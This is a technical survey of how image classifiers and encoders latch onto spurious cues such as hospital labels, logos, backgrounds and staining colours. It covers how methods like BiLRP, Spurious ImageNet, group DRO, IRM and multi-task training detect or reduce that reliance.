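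Networks can use cues that almost nobody would think to check for. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested systems that learn what normal products look like and then flag defects. One of them, PatchCore, uses features from a pretrained network. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, PatchCore's F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The share of defects missed by a simpler system, which compares pixels directly, rose from 4% to 26%. The cruder method had left fine noise in the pictures, and the systems had come to rely on it. Blurring every image before giving it to PatchCore almost closed the gap.

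The title refers to a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. As *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional changes in its handler's expression and posture. Researchers now use the horse's name for models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where Kauffmann works. All figures quoted from the study come from the 2024 preprint.

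In their main medical example of regrouping, they trained a linear classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the representation of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images and captions. All 272 training X-rays with COVID-19 came from a collection on GitHub. Of the 2,720 without it, 2,552 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and only 168 from GitHub.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on images with and without COVID, was 88.6%. On the GitHub images alone, it was 75.2%. The classifier gave false alarms on 40% of the GitHub images without COVID and on none of the NIH images.

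The 40% is 10 of 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but the difference between the two sources is too large to be due to chance. The test set had 70 images with COVID, all from GitHub, and 70 without, of which 45 came from the NIH. Calling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would give a balanced accuracy of 82.1% without using any information about the lungs. The classifier did better on the GitHub images than the 50% this rule would score, so it had learned something more, but not necessarily signs of the disease.

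Anyone who knew where each X-ray came from could have found the problem by grouping the images by source. Kauffmann and colleagues also wanted a method that works without that knowledge.

### Tracing the similarity of two images

The BiLRP method explains why an encoder gives two images similar representations. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides one output of a network among the parts of the image. LRP starts from the output and works backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed.

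BiLRP measures the similarity of images *x* and *x*′ by the dot product of their representations, Σₖ Φₖ(x)·Φₖ(x′). Let Rᵢₖ be the share of the number Φₖ(x) that LRP assigns to part *i* of the first image, and R′ⱼₖ the share of Φₖ(x′) that it assigns to part *j* of the second. The contribution of that pair of parts is then

contribution(i, j) = Σₖ Rᵢₖ · R′ⱼₖ

For example, suppose an encoder represents each X-ray by two numbers. In the first X-ray, the lungs contribute (1, 0) and a printed label contributes (0, 3), which gives (1, 3). In the second, the lungs contribute (1, 0) and the label (0, 2), which gives (1, 2). The similarity, measured by the dot product, is 1·1 + 3·2 = 7. The lungs account for 1 of the 7 and the labels for 6, so the encoder treats the X-rays as similar mainly because both have a label.

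BiLRP revealed much the same thing in PubMedCLIP. When two X-rays of COVID patients had similar representations, the similarity came from text-like annotations in both. Applying LRP to the finished classifier suggested that it relied on annotations too. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, the false alarms occurred because the GitHub images without COVID had different annotations from the NIH images, which made up most of the negative examples.

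BiLRP does not require the source of each image or a particular target task, but a person still has to look at the highlighted pairs and recognise that the text is irrelevant.

The team also examined four ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on general images. They trained linear classifiers on the encoders' features for two tasks, distinguishing eight kinds of truck and distinguishing 16 kinds of fish. According to BiLRP, CLIP compared garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner of the picture. For fish, CLIP focused on the faces of people in the pictures, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method, focused on the people's bodies.

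To check this, the researchers pasted a similar logo onto every truck in the test set. They also tested the fish classifiers only on pictures in which an object detector had found a person, and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer predicted the kind of fish. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
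|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

A map first suggested that CLIP used logos as a cue. The test that followed is convincing because the pictures differed only in the logo. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points when logos were added, and 55.1% of its errors on the altered pictures were trucks that it wrongly called garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. The team then located the cue in the network by removing the five filters in one of CLIP's early layers that responded most to text. Accuracy rose to 85.0% on the pictures with logos and was 85.2% on the originals.

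The fish result is less clear. SimCLR lost 3.6 points on pictures with people, but it did just as badly on pictures without them, so people can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is stronger for Barlow Twins, which did 5.5 points worse with people than without. Both encoders' mistakes also provide some evidence that they relied on people. More than 70% of their errors on pictures with people were answers from the six classes that most often show people in the original data, such as coho salmon and sturgeon. For the encoder trained on labels, the figure was 55.4%.

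Kauffmann and colleagues call all the encoders except the last one unsupervised, even CLIP and PubMedCLIP, which learned from captions. Their two strongest examples, the X-rays and the truck logos, come from these image-text models. Reading text in a picture helps a model match the picture with its caption, so this kind of training could plausibly have caused the reliance on text. For encoders that learned from images alone, the evidence is the fish test, which is weaker.

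### Searching ImageNet for unknown cues

BiLRP can suggest which cue a network uses, but someone has to choose which pairs of images to inspect. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features they call harmful. A feature is harmful if it is enough to make a classifier name the class when the object is absent.

The method starts from the last layer, which computes the score for class *k* by summing the terms wₖⱼ φⱼ(x), one for each number in the representation φ(x), and adding a constant. For each class, it applies principal component analysis to these terms across its training images to find the directions in which the images vary most. The score can then be written as a constant plus one contribution from each direction. In the hummingbird class, one direction distinguished the images with a bird feeder. About 15%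 of the hummingbird training images showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one.

Neuhaus and colleagues examined 128 directions per class. For each direction, a program started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase the direction's contribution. If the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird, yet the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful feature. This procedure produces meaningless noise in an ordinary network, so they used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels.

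A researcher then inspected the ten most confident results for each class, along with training images and heat maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the findings, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

Besides using generated images, researchers searched 9 million photographs for ones that contained the feature but not the object. Four ImageNet networks classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti without trains as freight cars, and eucalyptus without animals as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures contained bees, and the networks still classified them as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class and would have been correct.

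They built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from such photographs, with 75 pictures for each of 100 features. The metric is the AUC, which in the hummingbird example is the probability that a network gives a higher hummingbird score to a random picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture of a feeder without one. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 features for two architectures.

| Training | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-L |
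|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 | 0.803 |
| ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| ImageNet-21k only | 0.931 | 0.943 |

ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet collection. It has separate categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. The results are good evidence that broader pretraining can reduce reliance on spurious features, and that most of the benefit survives fine-tuning. But pretraining on ImageNet-21k didn't remove the problem, and networks pretrained on much larger web collections did no better. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs scored 0.879.

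The scores don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified it, so the photographs are unusually difficult.

The list of 322 features is also incomplete. An earlier search, for the Salient ImageNet dataset, used looser criteria and found 630 features in 357 classes, but it missed the hummingbird's feeder. The newer method leaves out cues that influence an answer but aren't enough to produce it on their own. It also depends on a person recognising an object that doesn't belong to the class, so it would probably miss a cue like the fine noise in the factory photographs.

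Researchers who know the direction can remove the cue without retraining the network. Neuhaus and colleagues cancelled the contribution of each spurious direction whenever it was positive. For the network used in their search, this raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. For the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the average AUC rose much less, from 0.917 to 0.925.

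### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, test individual images by leaving parts of them out. A vision transformer typically cuts an image into 196 square patches and processes them as a list. Their method drops one patch from the list, runs the network again and records how much its confidence in the correct class falls:

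Δₖ = confidence with all patches − confidence without patch *k*

Covering a patch with grey would also hide it, but the grey square itself might affect the network's output. Dropping the patch avoids this problem, though that isn't possible with ordinary convolutional networks.

Next, the method compares the patches inside the box that human annotators drew around the object with those outside it:

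maximum spuriosity index = largest Δ outside the box / largest Δ inside the box

If the most important patch inside the box contributes 10 points of confidence and the most important one outside contributes 5, the index is 0.5. A value above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the object. A second index compares averages instead of maxima.

The team applied this to three transformers with the same architecture, using 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly. They had excluded pictures in which the box covered nearly the whole image.

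| Training method | Maximum index | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.68 | 0.61 |

DINO relied least on image content outside the box, and the masked autoencoder relied on it most, although both pretrain without labels. In Kauffmann and colleagues' pictures of fish, by contrast, the network trained on labels relied more on the fish than the self-supervised ones did. The two studies used different encoders and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general statement that self-supervised features are more or less spurious than supervised ones.

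Some of the highest values came from watermarks, which are clearly spurious cues. Others are harder to interpret. Ping-pong balls had an average maximum index of 4.83 with DINO, but a ball may fill only a single patch, and a person would also use the table and the players to identify it. In one picture of rapeseed, the annotator had boxed only a few plants in a field full of them. Kang and colleagues therefore describe the index as a measure of reliance on content outside the box, which isn't always spurious.

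The method may also miss the kind of cue that matters most in Waterbirds. If a lake fills a hundred patches, removing one leaves 99 that still show it, so each patch has little influence even if the answer depends entirely on the lake. Because the scores leave out the combined effects of several patches, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, a low index is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Can explanation maps find an unknown cue?

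A 2022 paper by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, challenged the idea that maps of the important parts of an image can reveal a cue nobody had thought to test. Neuhaus and colleagues sum up that paper and an earlier one by the same group as finding "mixed success". Kang and colleagues cite a finding that some methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random weights. A plausible map isn't good evidence of what a network learned in training if an untrained network gives a similar one.

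How people interpret a heat map also depends on what they already suspect. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on hospital labels will notice a bright spot on the label, while someone who doesn't may think a bright spot at the edge of the lung marks a symptom. A map can also show where the network found its evidence without showing what the evidence was. If it highlights a bird, the classifier might be using the bird's shape, its colour or the sharpness of the photograph.

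Kauffmann and colleagues reply that their analysis doesn't require prior knowledge of the cue and can help a person identify it. The truck logos support this claim, since the maps led to a prediction that held when the researchers altered the pictures. Pahde and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, also report using a framework based on interpretability methods to find and reduce biases in three types of network. They used four medical datasets that included both real and controlled artefacts.

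These successes show that maps can find some unknown cues, but not how many they miss. An engineer would need to know that before trusting maps that reveal no unwanted cues. Maps seem to work best for cues that occupy a definite place and that a person can name, like a logo or a feeder. It makes sense to use maps to identify suspected cues and then test those cues on altered images, as the better studies did.

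### Encoders that recognise the hospital

Laboratories stain tissue before pathologists examine it under a microscope, and the colours vary with each laboratory's procedure and equipment. A heat map could not easily isolate colour as a cue, because it covers the whole picture. If one hospital treats more patients with a certain cancer, an encoder that recognises the hospital by these colours could help a classifier guess the diagnosis for the wrong reason.

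de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders pretrained on pathology images. They collected 2,000 small image patches of five types of cancer from five medical centres, and trained logistic regressions on the frozen features to predict either the cancer or the centre.

They also calculated a robustness index from each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the representation:

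robustness index = number of neighbours with the same cancer type / number of neighbours from the same centre

with both numbers summed over all patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. The table shows four of the encoders, with accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Cancer type | Medical centre | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
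| Phikon | 82.9 | 98.7 | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0 | 99.3 | 0.74 |
| UNI | 71.3 | 95.6 | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4 | 96.0 | 0.93 |

All four identified the centre better than the cancer. Only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had a lower index than Phikon, so newer versions weren't always better.

Encoders that were better at predicting cancer type also tended to be better at predicting the centre. De Jong and colleagues ask whether the accuracy on cancer types might depend on features of the centre. That can't be the main explanation in these data, because most centres supplied most of the cancer types in equal numbers. A classifier given only the centre would predict the right type about a quarter of the time, far below 83%. A more detailed encoder may make both the cancer type and the centre easier to predict.

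The 99.3% accuracy is, again, only a probe result. To find out whether the centre affected the diagnosis, de Jong and colleagues took patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had misclassified and checked which centres the neighbours that caused the error came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images, so a neighbour would come from the patch's own centre 20% of the time by chance. With Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours that caused the error came from the patch's own centre in more than 95% of cases.

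That is strong evidence that the staining or something else about the centre causes errors in this classifier. But a nearest-neighbour rule has no weights to adjust, so it can't learn to ignore the centre. A linear head trained on balanced data might learn to, much as retraining the last layer made classifiers on Waterbirds rely less on the background.

Later work suggests that correction helps only partly. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues compared 20 pathology encoders and found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with none fully robust. These scores may not be on the same scale as de Jong and colleagues' index, which has no upper limit. Encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. Kömen and colleagues also standardised the images' colours and adjusted the representations to remove differences between centres, but accuracy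 still dropped from one centre to another.

Other researchers are trying to change the encoders themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten encoders and evaluates them on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The number of centres matters because a correction that works for five may fail on the staining of a sixth.

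Measuring the signature is also difficult. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses a different index, based on how tightly the images from each centre cluster, and compares it with the robustness index. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* found centre signatures in Phikon-v2 as well, and weaker ones in contrastive encoders trained on a single, well-curated dataset. But it warns that differences in tissue type, patient age and disease stage can distort such clusters. Two hospitals may treat different kinds of patients, so an encoder can separate their images partly by features that a diagnosis should depend on.

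## Can more constraints in training force the intended features?

Tests on a trained network can miss a spurious feature, so it would be better if training prevented the network from learning one. The natural way to try this is to add constraints, such as more examples, more tasks, a required invariance or a penalty for relying on the wrong parts of an image. This approach could be called "over-constrained training", though that isn't an established term in machine learning.

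A model with two weights shows when extra conditions help. It predicts

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂

where x₁ is the intended feature and x₂ is a spurious one. If both equal y in every training example, each example gives the same equation, a + b = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all fit perfectly, and a million more examples of the same kind would rule out none of them. But a single example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and y = 1 adds the equation a − b = 1, and then only a = 1, b = 0 fits.

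The new equation helps because it is independent of the old one, meaning that it is not a multiple of a + b = 1. Adding more multiples of the old equation would not narrow down the possible values of a and b.

Even an independent constraint can have little effect in practice. Suppose the training set has 999 ordinary examples and one conflicting one, and training minimises the average squared error plus a small weight penalty, 0.002(a² + b²). The best weights are then about a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The penalty is lower when the weight is split between the two features, and one example in a thousand adds too little to the average error to prevent the split.

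### Equally good models that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data like the training data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair of values and about 5% with the second. A separate estimate of how long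 patients stay infectious would distinguish the two pairs, while more early case counts would not.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. The table shows each set's average accuracy and the standard deviation across its networks, in percentage points. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions.

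| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied about 20 times as much. ImageNet accuracy therefore didn't reliably predict accuracy on the altered images. Starting from the same encoder didn't remove the variation between BiT networks. But the networks hardly differed on the brightness test, so ImageNet training does determine some of their properties.

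D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in how much text models relied on associations between gender and profession, which, unlike pixelation, are a spurious feature. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the task. The researchers then checked whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seeds.

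Other failures have a different cause. In one case that D'Amour and colleagues cite, a classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect information that isn't in the rest of the picture, so a network that uses it can be more accurate on such data than any network that ignores it. In that case, a constraint that rules out the ink will reduce accuracy. But if several solutions are equally accurate, a constraint can select the intended one without reducing accuracy.

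### Do many tasks leave only one representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations can support all of them. A network that has to solve a thousand tasks at once therefore has less freedom in what it learns than a network that has to solve one. They credit the idea to Cao and Yamins, whose contravariance principle is that harder goals have fewer solutions.

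The argument is strongest when it combines the number of tasks with the network's size and bias towards simple solutions. A shortcut that solves one task will often fail on another, so each new task eliminates some shortcuts. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent a solution that survives. Simplicity bias, which favoured the shortcut when there was only one task, should then favour the simplest representation that works for all the tasks. Huh and colleagues think this would be a statistical model of the world that produced the images. Self-supervised methods fit the argument well, because rebuilding randomly hidden parts of a picture amounts to solving many tasks.

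Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training method and data. Models that did well on more tasks from a standard transfer set also had representations more similar to each other. To measure similarity, they listed each image's nearest neighbours in two representations and calculated how much the lists overlapped.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about pairs of networks that solve the same task. In one of them, the representations of two networks match at two neighbouring layers up to a linear transformation and a shift. The share of individual units in the earlier layer that match exactly, apart from their scale, is then at least

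m / d

where d is the number of units in that layer and m is the smallest number whose nonlinearity any network of that design needs to solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80% of the units match. If the task needs only five, the theorem guarantees only 5%.

The proof uses the bend at z = 0 in a common kind of unit, which outputs max(0, z). A linear transformation can't remove this bend. If the bend affects the next layer and the two networks match at that layer, both must have a unit that bends in the same place. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, networks that match at the last layer also match at all earlier layers.

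These theorems give good reason to expect that two lean solutions to a hard task will resemble each other. They don't show that either solution uses the intended feature, because two networks that both rely on the lake can also match perfectly.

Training on many tasks, like training on a million ordinary examples, may not force the intended features if one shortcut works for all of them. Suppose every photograph of a waterbird shows water. A network could then do fairly well at naming the type of bird, deciding whether it has webbed feet and deciding whether it eats fish, all by detecting water. Drawing the bird's outline, however, requires the network to separate the bird from the water. Adding that one task could constrain the encoder more than adding a hundred questions that share the same shortcut.

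*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) similarly argues, from its own theorem, that representations converge if the tasks together span the underlying properties of the data, and that the variety of the tasks matters most. Tasks that span these properties may still not be enough in practice. In Yang, Zhang and Bottou's two-feature counterexample, the tasks together involved both features, but an encoder that favoured few features could still keep only one.

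*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tests the many-tasks argument in a controlled setting, training models on seven geometric tasks about the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Models trained on several tasks developed similar maps of the cities even when they had no tasks in common, which supports the argument. But when the researchers pretrained models on all seven tasks and then fine-tuned them to add new cities, some of the tasks kept the models from fitting the new cities consistently into the map. Learning many tasks produced a good representation of the original cities but did not ensure that it would adapt well.

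Convergence to an accurate model of the world may also preserve spurious features. Under idealised assumptions, Huh and colleagues derive the representation that some contrastive methods would reach if they treated observations close together in time as partners. The dot product of the representations of two observations, *p* and *q*, would be

log [P(p | q) / P(p)]

plus a constant, where P(p | q) is the probability of observing *p* near *q*. If ducks appear near lakes eight times as often as they appear overall, the logarithm is about 2.1, so the duck and the lake get similar representations. This is accurate, since ducks do live on lakes, but it is no help to a classifier that has to recognise a duck in a car park. Huh and colleagues themselves expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, not to remove them.

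And even if more pretraining tasks make the duck easier to read, the head still learns from the target data whether to use it.

The evidence for convergence is also incomplete. In a comparison of vision models with language models, similarity rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If we took an item's ten nearest neighbours in each model, the two sets would share fewer than two on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

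### Invariances that remove too much

Engineers can also require the representation to stay the same when a chosen property of the image changes. If T changes that property, the requirement is

f(x) = f(T(x))

Training an encoder to ignore a property works well if the property is irrelevant to the target task, but it can make the task impossible if the property is the intended feature. For example, two equally common species of flower might differ only in colour, one yellow and one red. If training forces the encoder to give a flower the same representation in either colour, no head can identify the species with more than 50% accuracy, however many photographs it learns from.

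In the two-weight model, the equivalent mistake is to require that x₁ have no effect, so that a = 0. Together with a + b = 1, this gives b = 1, which is a unique solution but the spurious one. Adding the conflicting example would then leave no exact solution.

Contrastive methods enforce invariance only approximately, so the features usually keep some colour information. Still, a general-purpose encoder has to work for tasks that nobody has specified yet, and an invariance that helps on one task can hurt performance on another. Adding an invariance is safer once the target task is known.

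Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do this for backgrounds. They cut the object out of each training photograph and use an image generator to produce four versions with new surroundings, such as a lake or a forest. They then use contrastive learning to train the encoder to match versions of the same object, which it can't do by background. Finally, they fine-tune the network with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on Waterbirds and two other photo datasets with misleading contexts.

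| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

The gain over last-layer retraining is large on MetaShift but negligible on the other two datasets. The new method also used group labels throughout training, while last-layer retraining used them only on held-out images. Yadav and colleagues ran a better test of the invariance itself, in which they kept the generated pictures but skipped the contrastive stage. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%, so requiring the encoder to ignore the background added a benefit beyond that of more varied pictures.

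### When worst-group training loses its force

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of conflicting examples has little influence. Group DRO gives such a group more weight by minimising

max over g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss on group *g*. In practice, it keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it at every step by exp(η L_g), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.01, the setting that Yadav and colleagues used, a group whose loss is higher than another's by 1 gains about 1% in relative weight per step.

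Minimising the worse of the two group losses solves the earlier problem with 999 ordinary examples and one conflicting example. With the same weight penalty, it gives a ≈ 0.998 and b = 0, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 for ordinary training. The two groups now count equally, so the penalty no longer favours the spurious feature.

The advantage can disappear if the model is able to memorise. Suppose the weight penalty is removed and a third input marks the conflicting example, with a value of 10 for that example and 0 for all others. The model can now use the marker to fit the conflicting example without learning which feature to rely on. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error ends at about a = 0.51, b = 0.49 and a marker weight of 0.098. The result is the same whether training minimises the average error or gives the conflicting example a hundred times more weight,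 because these weights fit every example exactly. On a new conflicting example, which has no marker, the model predicts 0.02 instead of 1.

Repetition does matter for a model that can memorise. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land. With that many conflicting examples, each with its own marker, the prediction for a new one rises to 0.53. With 500, it rises to 0.91, because learning the shared rule becomes easier than memorising each exception.

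Large networks can often fit every training image. Once the loss on every group is close to zero, the group weights hardly change, and giving a group more weight has little effect. A strong penalty on the network's weights, or stopping training early, can prevent the network from fitting every image and leave errors in the worst group to learn from. The paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds is subtitled "On the Importance of Regularization for Worst-Case Generalization".

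Group DRO also protects only the groups that someone has listed. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any division of the data into two or more groups includes at least one whose omission causes a problem. When that group is left out, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or some solution that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does.

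For example, suppose a model has to be one of two classifiers and the three groups are equally common.

| Classifier | Error on group A | Error on group B | Error on group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 30% |

Ordinary training selects the first classifier, which has the lower average error. If nobody has listed group C, group DRO selects the second, because its worst error on A and B is 15%, compared with 20% for the first. That choice triples the error on C. With all three groups listed, group DRO would also select the first classifier.

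The theorem shows only that such a group exists, not that every unlisted group suffers. Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method that needs no list of groups. It gives more weight to held-out examples for which a trained classifier has low confidence in the correct label, finds the few directions in which their representations vary most, and corrects the classifier's head only along those directions. Without group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 0.9 points on records of heart patients and 6.1 points on intensive-care records. It depends on the errors sharing some structure in the representation, so it may not help a rare group whose errors are unrelated.

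### One rule for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, to find a representation on which the same head is best in all of them. If tissue colour predicts cancer strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, no single head makes the best use of colour at both, so IRM should discard colour.

The difficulty is that several unreliable features can combine into one that looks reliable. Let *y* be the quantity to predict, and let s₁ and s₂ be spurious features whose links to *y* differ between two environments:

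| Environment | s₁ | s₂ | s₁ + s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | y + noise | 3y + noise | 4y + noise |
| B | 3y + noise | y + noise | 4y + noise |

Neither s₁ nor s₂ is stable by itself, but their sum has the same relation to *y* in both environments, so it satisfies the condition. It may even predict *y* better in those environments than the intended feature does. If the intended feature is *y* plus noise of the same variance as the noise in s₁ and s₂, then (s₁ + s₂)/4 has only an eighth of that feature's noise variance, and the best head gives it eight times as much weight. In a new environment where both spurious links are reversed, the predictions would have the wrong sign.

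A third environment in which s₁ and s₂ each equal *y* plus noise would expose the problem, because their sum there is 2*y* plus noise and no other combination of the two passes in all three environments. In this linear setting, ruling out every combination takes more environments than there are spurious features. The environments also have to differ in independent ways, so ten hospitals with the same equipment might count as only one environment.

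On the heart-patient records, IRM had a worst-group accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training. Gourabathina and colleagues withheld group labels in that test, so the result is weak evidence about how IRM would do with well-chosen environments. It does show that adding an invariance objective can lower a classifier's worst-group accuracy.

### Telling the network where to look

If a person knows which part of the picture matters, training can use that knowledge directly. Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, an honours thesis at Brown University, proposes a method called Right for the Right Regions. A frozen system based on CLIP and DINO produces a map of where the named object appears in each training photograph. A second map shows which positions in the classifier's last convolutional layer contribute to its score for the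 correct class. Training minimises

classification loss + λ · KL(object map ‖ classifier's map)

where KL measures how much two distributions differ and λ sets the strength of the constraint. The classifier first trains on the labels alone, and the second term comes in later, because using both from the start can make training unstable. The thesis reports better results than ordinary training and several competing methods on three benchmarks, including Waterbirds.

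A person supplies only lists of words for the objects and for common backgrounds, and doesn't have to draw outlines by hand. But CLIP then locates the object, and Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP itself relied on logos to recognise garbage trucks. If CLIP's map highlights the wrong part of the image, the constraint trains the classifier to rely on that part too.

The constraint is also weaker than it appears. Yang's formulas scale the classifier's map to lie between 0 and 1 before converting it into a distribution, so the strongest position can get at most *e* (about 2.7) times the weight of the weakest. Each position in a late layer of a convolutional network also draws on a wide area of the picture, so a classifier could satisfy the constraint with a position over the duck that still carries information about the lake.

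*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) steers the network instead of penalising it. The method, PrimeNet, crops the most prominent object from the photograph and makes a rough guess at the label from the crop alone. The main network receives this guess along with the whole photograph. Because the guess is an easy feature that is usually right, simplicity bias now favours the intended solution. However, the method doesn't force the network to find that solution, because it could still use the background.

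A small experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how powerful such a hint can be. They trained a network on values of *x* between 0 and 1, with targets from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x plus a little noise. The curve 1.5x⁴ + 2x is very similar in that range, but the two separate quickly above 1. The table shows the network's error against each curve for values between 1 and 2, after training with different hints.

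| Hint | Error against the x⁵ curve | Error against the x⁴ curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.13 | 8.84 |
| x⁵ | 0.24 | 9.08 |
| x⁴ | 9.06 | 0.26 |

All three networks fitted the training range about equally well. The network with the correct hint also followed the true curve far outside that range. With the wrong hint, the network followed the wrong curve almost as closely, even though every training target came from the true one. Training on correct data didn't overcome the wrong hint, so accuracy outside the training range depended on whether the person who chose the hint was right.

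### Keeping several candidates

If the training data can't identify the intended feature, another option is to learn several candidates and choose between them later. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, do this for the hardest case, where the spurious feature matches the label in every labelled example. With two classes and two candidates, their method, ACE, works as follows:

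1. Train two classifiers to fit the labelled examples.
2. Apply both to unlabelled images from the setting where the finished classifier will work.
3. Find the images on which they already disagree most, and train them to disagree more confidently there.
4. Label a few of the disputed images and keep the classifier that gets them right.

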